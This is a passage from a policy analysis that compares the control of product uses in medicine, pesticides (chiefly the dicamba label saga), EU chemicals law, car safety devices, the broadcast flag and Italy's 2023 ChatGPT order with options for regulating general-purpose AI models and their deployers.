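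Medicines also have a defined list of uses. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) studied US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 using 9,872 pairings of a drug with a condition it is meant to treat, and 34,138 pairings of a drug with a condition that makes it unsuitable. Nobody could compile such a list for a general-purpose model. Its acceptable-use policy forbids some purposes and leaves almost everything else open, so "off-label" has no clear meaning. The comparison works better for the CV-screening product, because the firm that sells it has to state what it is for.

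| | Medicine in the US | Hosted general-purpose model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the use | A licensed prescriber | Any customer, within the developer's terms | Anyone who downloads it |
| Who else can refuse a particular use | The pharmacist, or an insurer that will not pay | The developer, through filters or by closing an account | Usually nobody |
| What records exist | Diagnoses, prescriptions and insurance claims | The developer's logs, which rarely show the outcome | Normally none |

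The developer of a hosted model can examine requests as they arrive and block some of them, whereas a drug company cannot stop a tablet from working in the wrong patient. But the fentanyl programme shows why approving a customer is not enough. A developer that copied the FDA's later correction would have to ask for evidence about each task, which would be practical for a few dangerous abilities but not for millions of ordinary requests.

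Outside researchers could measure the programme's failure because insurers had recorded what each patient received. For most uses of AI, no independent party keeps a comparable record.

Models also change more often than medicines do. Congress added a partial solution to device law in the same 2022 act that settled the FDA's power to ban individual uses of a device. The FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA can require the plan to include performance standards and a duty to notify if the device stops working as intended. An AI regulator could agree a similar plan with the maker of a CV-screening product, with a maximum error rate for each age group. Writing one for the underlying model would be much harder, because "working as intended" depends on how each customer uses it.

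## Pesticides, chemicals, vehicles, broadcasting and data protection

American pesticide law controls use much more directly than American medicines law. Doctors can usually prescribe a drug off-label, but the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for anyone to use a registered pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling". Every registered product carries a warning of this, according to NPIC's *Regulation of Pesticide Labels*, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) controls most of what the label contains. The EPA can therefore use label approval to set rules for farmers it has never dealt with, such as a maximum wind speed for spraying. Farmers who break these rules risk fines, and prosecution if they do so knowingly.

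An AI developer's acceptable-use policy lacks the legal force of a pesticide label, and a customer who ignores it risks little more than losing an account. A label with legal force could also bind people who download an open-weight model, whom the developer cannot cut off. But the regulator would have to write conditions that users can follow and check whether they do. The EPA has struggled to do both with the weedkiller dicamba.

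### Dicamba and the forty-page label

Farmers have used the weedkiller dicamba for more than fifty years. It kills most broadleaf plants, including many crops and trees. Droplets blow away during spraying, and in hot weather the chemical can evaporate from leaves days later and drift for a mile or more. Farmers therefore used it mainly before their crops came up. Then Monsanto, which Bayer later bought, developed soybeans and cotton that tolerate dicamba, so that farmers could spray a growing field and kill only the weeds.

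Two agencies with separate mandates oversaw this change. The Department of Agriculture cleared the seeds in 2015, and Monsanto sold them for the 2016 season, before the EPA had approved any dicamba product for spraying over the growing crop. Some farmers illegally sprayed older dicamba products instead. The EPA could do nothing about the seeds. *Status of Over-the-Top Dicamba* (Tindall, Becker and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the EPA's options but left out removing the tolerance trait because that was outside the agency's mandate.

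From late 2016 the EPA approved three products that evaporated less, and predicted that the label would eliminate exposure beyond the treated field. In 2017, the first season, university scientists estimated that dicamba damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans, about 4% of the American crop. The EPA responded by adding conditions to the label, and a year later it added more. By the end of 2018 the label was forty pages long. A farmer could spray only:

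- between one hour after sunrise and two hours before sunset;
- in a wind of 3 to 10 miles per hour that was not blowing towards sensitive crops next door;
- when no layer of warm air was trapping cool air near the ground, and no heavy rain was due within 24 hours;
- from no more than 24 inches above the plants, at no more than 15 miles per hour;
- within 45 days of planting soybeans, or 60 days of planting cotton.

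A federal appeals court struck down the approval in June 2020. In *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Fletcher (2020) wrote that the EPA had ignored extensive evidence that even conscientious farmers could not comply. For example, two Purdue University specialists had calculated that the rules on wind, rain and trapped air allowed spraying at one Indiana site for only 47 of the 720 hours in June 2018. Only two days had eight or more legal hours, and the calculation used an earlier, looser label.

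A Kentucky farmer told the EPA that nobody could legally spray one field, because the label prohibited spraying in still air and any wind would blow towards the sensitive crops surrounding it. The same farmer reported that some violators considered a fine cheaper than a poor harvest. In a survey of commercial sprayers in Illinois, however, about 66% said their operators had been able to follow the label, and 28% said they had been able to most of the time. Respondents were judging their own compliance, so the true rates may have been lower.

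The same problem could arise with AI in hiring. Suppose the instructions for a CV-screening product legally required a recruiter to spend two minutes on each rejected CV. If the software rejected half of 400 applications, a recruiter with one afternoon for the task would need almost seven hours.

### Damage from farmers who followed the rules

The EPA approved dicamba again in October 2020, less than five months after the ruling. It more than doubled the standard buffer zone to 240 feet, required an additive that reduces evaporation, and set a cutoff date for spraying each crop. The agency was 90% confident that dicamba would stay on the field. But it received about 3,500 reports of damage from the 2021 season, and found little change in their number, severity or geographic spread.

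The real number of incidents was probably much higher. An earlier comparison with a survey of soybean growers suggested that the EPA heard about only one incident in 25. If that ratio held in 2021, there were almost 90,000 incidents that year. Tindall and colleagues also cite a survey of nearly 300 Midwestern growers of fruit, vegetables and other specialty crops, in which only 6% said they reported herbicide damage every time they found it. The most common reason for not reporting damage, given by 51%, was to avoid bad relations with neighbours.

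Tindall and colleagues concluded that misuse and legal use both contributed to the damage, but they could not say how much came from farmers breaking the rules and how much from rules that did not work. South Dakota investigated 23 incidents and found violations in 15 and none in the other eight. The most common violations were poor records and missing training, neither of which causes herbicide drift, though in four cases the farmer had used the wrong dose.

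Simpler rules have had mixed results. For 2018, Minnesota banned spraying dicamba after 20 June and on days when the field was hotter than 85°F (29°C), two conditions that a farmer can easily check. Complaints there fell from 250 to 29, while in Illinois, which added no restrictions to the federal label, they rose from 245 to 330. But when Indiana and a few other states adopted the same cutoff date in 2020, complaints fell in only some of them (Scott, 2022, *2021 Drift Data Review & Dicamba Update*).

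Minnesota's improvement did not last either, and in 2021 it had more reported incidents than any other state. By then, the EPA had told states they could no longer tighten the federal label through the procedure many had been using. Minnesota had also created a way to report damage without requesting an investigation, so part of the rise may reflect easier reporting.

### The 2024 ruling and the present label

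In February 2024 a second court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, cancelled the 2020 approvals in *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), mainly because the EPA had not invited public comment. The judge also called the EPA's reasoning circular. The agency had assumed that the label would work and concluded that almost no dicamba would escape, so it had not estimated the cost of the damage. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it accepted a developer's claim that bias in a model was harmless because recruiters would check the rankings.

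The EPA let farmers use up existing stocks in 2024, but in 2025 they had no approved dicamba product to spray over growing crops. According to the Minnesota Department of Agriculture's *Reminder* (2026), the department had received complaints of dicamba damage every year since 2017 except 2025. At least in Minnesota, removing the product seems to have ended the complaints, which eight seasons of conditions on its use had failed to do. It also deprived farmers of one of their few effective treatments for weeds that resist other herbicides.

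The EPA reapproved three dicamba products on 6 February 2026. Its proposal would have let companies sell them for at least fifteen years, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, but the final approval covers only the 2026 and 2027 seasons. EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* describes the new conditions as the strictest it has ever set for dicamba. They halve the maximum yearly dose, double the amount of the additive that reduces evaporation, and ban spraying when the temperature is expected to reach 95°F (35°C).

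KCUR's *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (2026) reports that the EPA also loosened the label by dropping the rule against spraying after June, when hotter weather makes dicamba more likely to evaporate. Some states have kept their own cutoff dates. The last legal day is 12 June in Indiana and 12 or 30 June in Minnesota, depending on the location.

Both sides have gone to court over the approval. The National Family Farm Coalition's *Petition for Review* (2026), filed with three other groups, challenges the approval itself, while the American Soybean Association (2026) objects to some of its conditions. The EPA plans to use incident reports and compliance data after the 2027 season to decide whether to keep, change or end the approval. But KCUR reports that official investigators in Iowa may take a week to reach a damaged plant, and by then the herbicide may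 be undetectable.

A label can also limit people's right to sue. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that federal pesticide law blocked a state claim that Monsanto should have warned users of its Roundup weedkiller about cancer, according to KIOS's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). The court reasoned that the claim would add to the label the EPA had required. In 2020 a Missouri jury had awarded a peach farm $15 million against dicamba's makers for negligent design and failure to warn. The new ruling would probably affect the design claim less than the failure-to-warn claim, because a design claim does not depend on the label's wording. Lawmakers who want a government-approved label for AI models would have to decide whether approval protects the developer from lawsuits.

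### Chemicals and the user's own assessment

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, lets users depart from the manufacturer's conditions if they assess the risk themselves. Suppose a company makes a hazardous solvent, and a workshop uses it to clean metal parts. The law works roughly as follows:

1. A company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of the solvent a year assesses its "identified uses", and works out the conditions under which each is safe. One use might be cleaning parts in a closed machine with ventilation.
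2. The company attaches these conditions to the safety data sheet that it sends to business customers.
3. The workshop compares the conditions with what it actually does. If its staff wipe the parts by hand, the manufacturer's assessment does not cover them.
4. The workshop can then buy a closed machine, ask its supplier to assess hand-wiping, or find a supplier that already has. Otherwise it must generally write its own assessment and notify the European Chemicals Agency, although a user of less than a tonne a year does not need a full assessment.

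Companies must also pass information back up the supply chain. If the workshop finds that the recommended gloves dissolve, it must tell the supplier. A supplier that considers hand-wiping too dangerous can refuse to cover it, but must explain why.

The European Chemicals Agency cannot fine the workshop. National inspectors enforce the duties and have authority over users as well as manufacturers. For the most dangerous substances, EU law can also ban particular uses or require permission for them.

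Much of the information in this system is unreliable. In 2023 inspectors in 28 European countries jointly checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets and found that 35% did not comply with the rules. An earlier project had found problems in about half, so quality has improved. However, these figures do not measure whether workshops follow the sheets. A workshop that follows every instruction on a poor sheet may still expose its staff to hazardous chemicals.

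Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, and REACH suggests a way to handle this. A chemical's manufacturer does not have to list every use, because a company that wants to use the chemical in an unlisted way has to do extra work. An AI law could similarly let a developer test its model for translation and coding only. A screening firm that wanted to rank job applicants with the model would then have to ask the developer for a hiring test or carry one out itself.

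### Cars that check the driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates American cars, but the states license and police drivers. The agency can therefore influence how people drive mainly through car design. It did so with the 1974 models, most of which would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

This device, the seat-belt interlock, worked for many drivers. Leon Robertson observed cars on the road and found that about 59% of drivers of 1974 models were wearing a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. The rest of the 1974 drivers had got round the interlock, which they could do by disconnecting it or leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them.

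The interlock also annoyed people who had done nothing wrong, because a bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. In October 1974, little more than a year after the first cars with interlocks went on sale, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring them. Belt use was about 14% in the early 1980s. It later rose above 90%, largely because the states, beginning with New York in 1984, required people to wear belts and fined those who did not.

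The interlock failed more for political reasons than technical ones. A filter on an AI model could fail for similar reasons, because everyone who uses the model will notice the filter's false alarms, while the harm it prevents is mostly invisible.

Cars that receive software over the internet give NHTSA another option. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million American cars because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Autopilot can steer and brake, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Tesla updated the cars remotely, adding more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver's attention. Drivers who repeatedly failed the checks could temporarily lose access to the steering feature. An AI developer can change a hosted model in much the same way.

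Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency had learned of further crashes in updated cars and was concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The inquiry was still open more than a year later. In the investigation that led to the recall, the agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part.

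NHTSA could look for failures because manufacturers must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. But it found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, which make up about 18% of the crashes police record. A regulator that relies only on manufacturers for data may therefore miss most failures.

### The broadcast flag

A regulator without clear authority over an activity may lose in court before anyone can find out whether its rule works. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, adopted a rule against copying digital television programmes over the internet. Broadcasters could add code called a "broadcast flag" to a programme. From July 2005, new televisions and other devices that could receive digital broadcasts would have had to detect the flag and restrict redistribution.

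Libraries and consumer groups sued. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), three federal appeals judges in Washington unanimously struck down the rule. Congress had given the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio, including the equipment people use to receive it. The FCC argued that this authority covered televisions at all times. The judges held that it applied only while a television was receiving a broadcast, and the flag controlled what the television did with the programme afterwards.

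The judges also noted that Congress had passed specific laws when it wanted the FCC to regulate the design of televisions, such as a 1962 law on which channels they had to receive. Congress never passed such a law for the flag, and the FCC formally deleted the rule in 2011. Broadcasters could still have transmitted the flag, but manufacturers didn't have to make televisions that complied with it.

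A regulator with authority over a model's release could probably make the developer put a hidden mark in AI-generated images, because the developer adds the mark when the model produces them. It would need separate authority to make a social media company look for the mark. It would also need separate authority to order the retail chain to delete the screening firm's scores, even if a regulated model had produced them.

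### Italy's data protection authority and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority had no special powers over AI and acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT, then restored access on 28 April after adding an explanation of how it used data, a way to object to its use in training, and a question about the user's age.

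The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians made much more use of tools for evading internet blocks, such as virtual private networks, after the suspension began. But a large company could not ignore the order as easily as users could, and within a month the authority had won changes to the product, even though it had no mandate to approve it.

The authority found it harder to impose a lasting penalty. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, not being open enough with users, failing to report a data breach to the authority, and not properly checking users' ages. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. According to press reports in March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine.

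By the time of the fine, OpenAI had made Ireland its European base. Under the GDPR, the authority in a company's main EU country normally leads on cross-border cases, so the Italian authority sent its file to its Irish counterpart to deal with any continuing breaches. An emergency order can therefore work quickly even if the authority that issued it later loses control of the case.

Data protection authorities deal only with personal data, but the law they enforce applies to almost any organisation that handles it. The AI Office's mandate, by contrast, covers many risks but few organisations. Italy's data protection authority could investigate the model's developer, the screening firm and the retail chain, since all three may process applicants' details. In 2021 it fined the food-delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each, partly over the algorithms they used to manage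 riders.

### Comparing the cases with AI law

| Case | Can the regulator bind users? | How could users get round the rule? | How did the regulator learn about use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dicamba | Yes, through the label | By ignoring conditions that were hard to follow or check | Complaints, mostly from neighbours, who often kept quiet | Damage continued until the product was unavailable |
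| REACH | Yes, through national inspectors | By relying on poor data sheets, or on a lack of inspections | Inspections and notices from users | Information improved, but many sheets were still wrong |
| Seat-belt interlock | No, only through the car's design | By disconnecting it or buckling the belt behind them | Roadside surveys | Belt use rose, then Congress ended the requirement |
| Tesla Autopilot | No, only through the car's design | By reversing part of the remedy | Compulsory crash reports | A quick update to two million cars, with doubts about its effect |
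| Broadcast flag | No | They did not need to | The rule never took effect | A court struck it down |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Yes, if they process personal data for work | By using tools that evade blocks | Public reports and its own investigation | Quick changes to the product, but the fine did not last |

Regulation could take effect quickly without binding users, and binding them was not enough to make the effect last. The fastest changes came where one company controlled the product after sale and could alter every copy, as Tesla and OpenAI did. The dicamba label had the greatest legal force over users, but it depended on thousands of farmers following conditions that were hard to meet and harder to check. Seat belt use rose permanently only after a second authority, with power over drivers, supported what the car's designers had done.

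If a hosted model poses a serious systemic risk, the AI Office can similarly have its developer change it for everyone at once. The developer can't do this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, much as a pesticide manufacturer can't change dicamba that is already in a farmer's shed.

The EU will also have a kind of binding label, because from December 2027 the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions. National authorities will enforce this. The retail chain would then break the law if the screening firm's instructions required a person to check rejections and nobody did. But those instructions come with the finished system, and the rules for models place no similar duty on the firm's customers.

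The Act partly copies the chemical industry's arrangement too. A company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose its provider did not intend can become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The company is then in a similar position to the workshop that has to write its own assessment, although the AI rule applies only to the listed high-risk uses. Deployers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to the provider. For other systems, nobody has a general duty to tell a model's developer how the model performs in practice.

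The American state laws on frontier models have neither a binding label nor a duty on users to assess what they do.

AI regulators also lack the independent evidence that some of these older regulators can use. NHTSA has police records to compare with Tesla's data, and an inspector can measure the solvent in a workshop's air. For CV screening, the best evidence is in the files of the screening firm and the retail chain.
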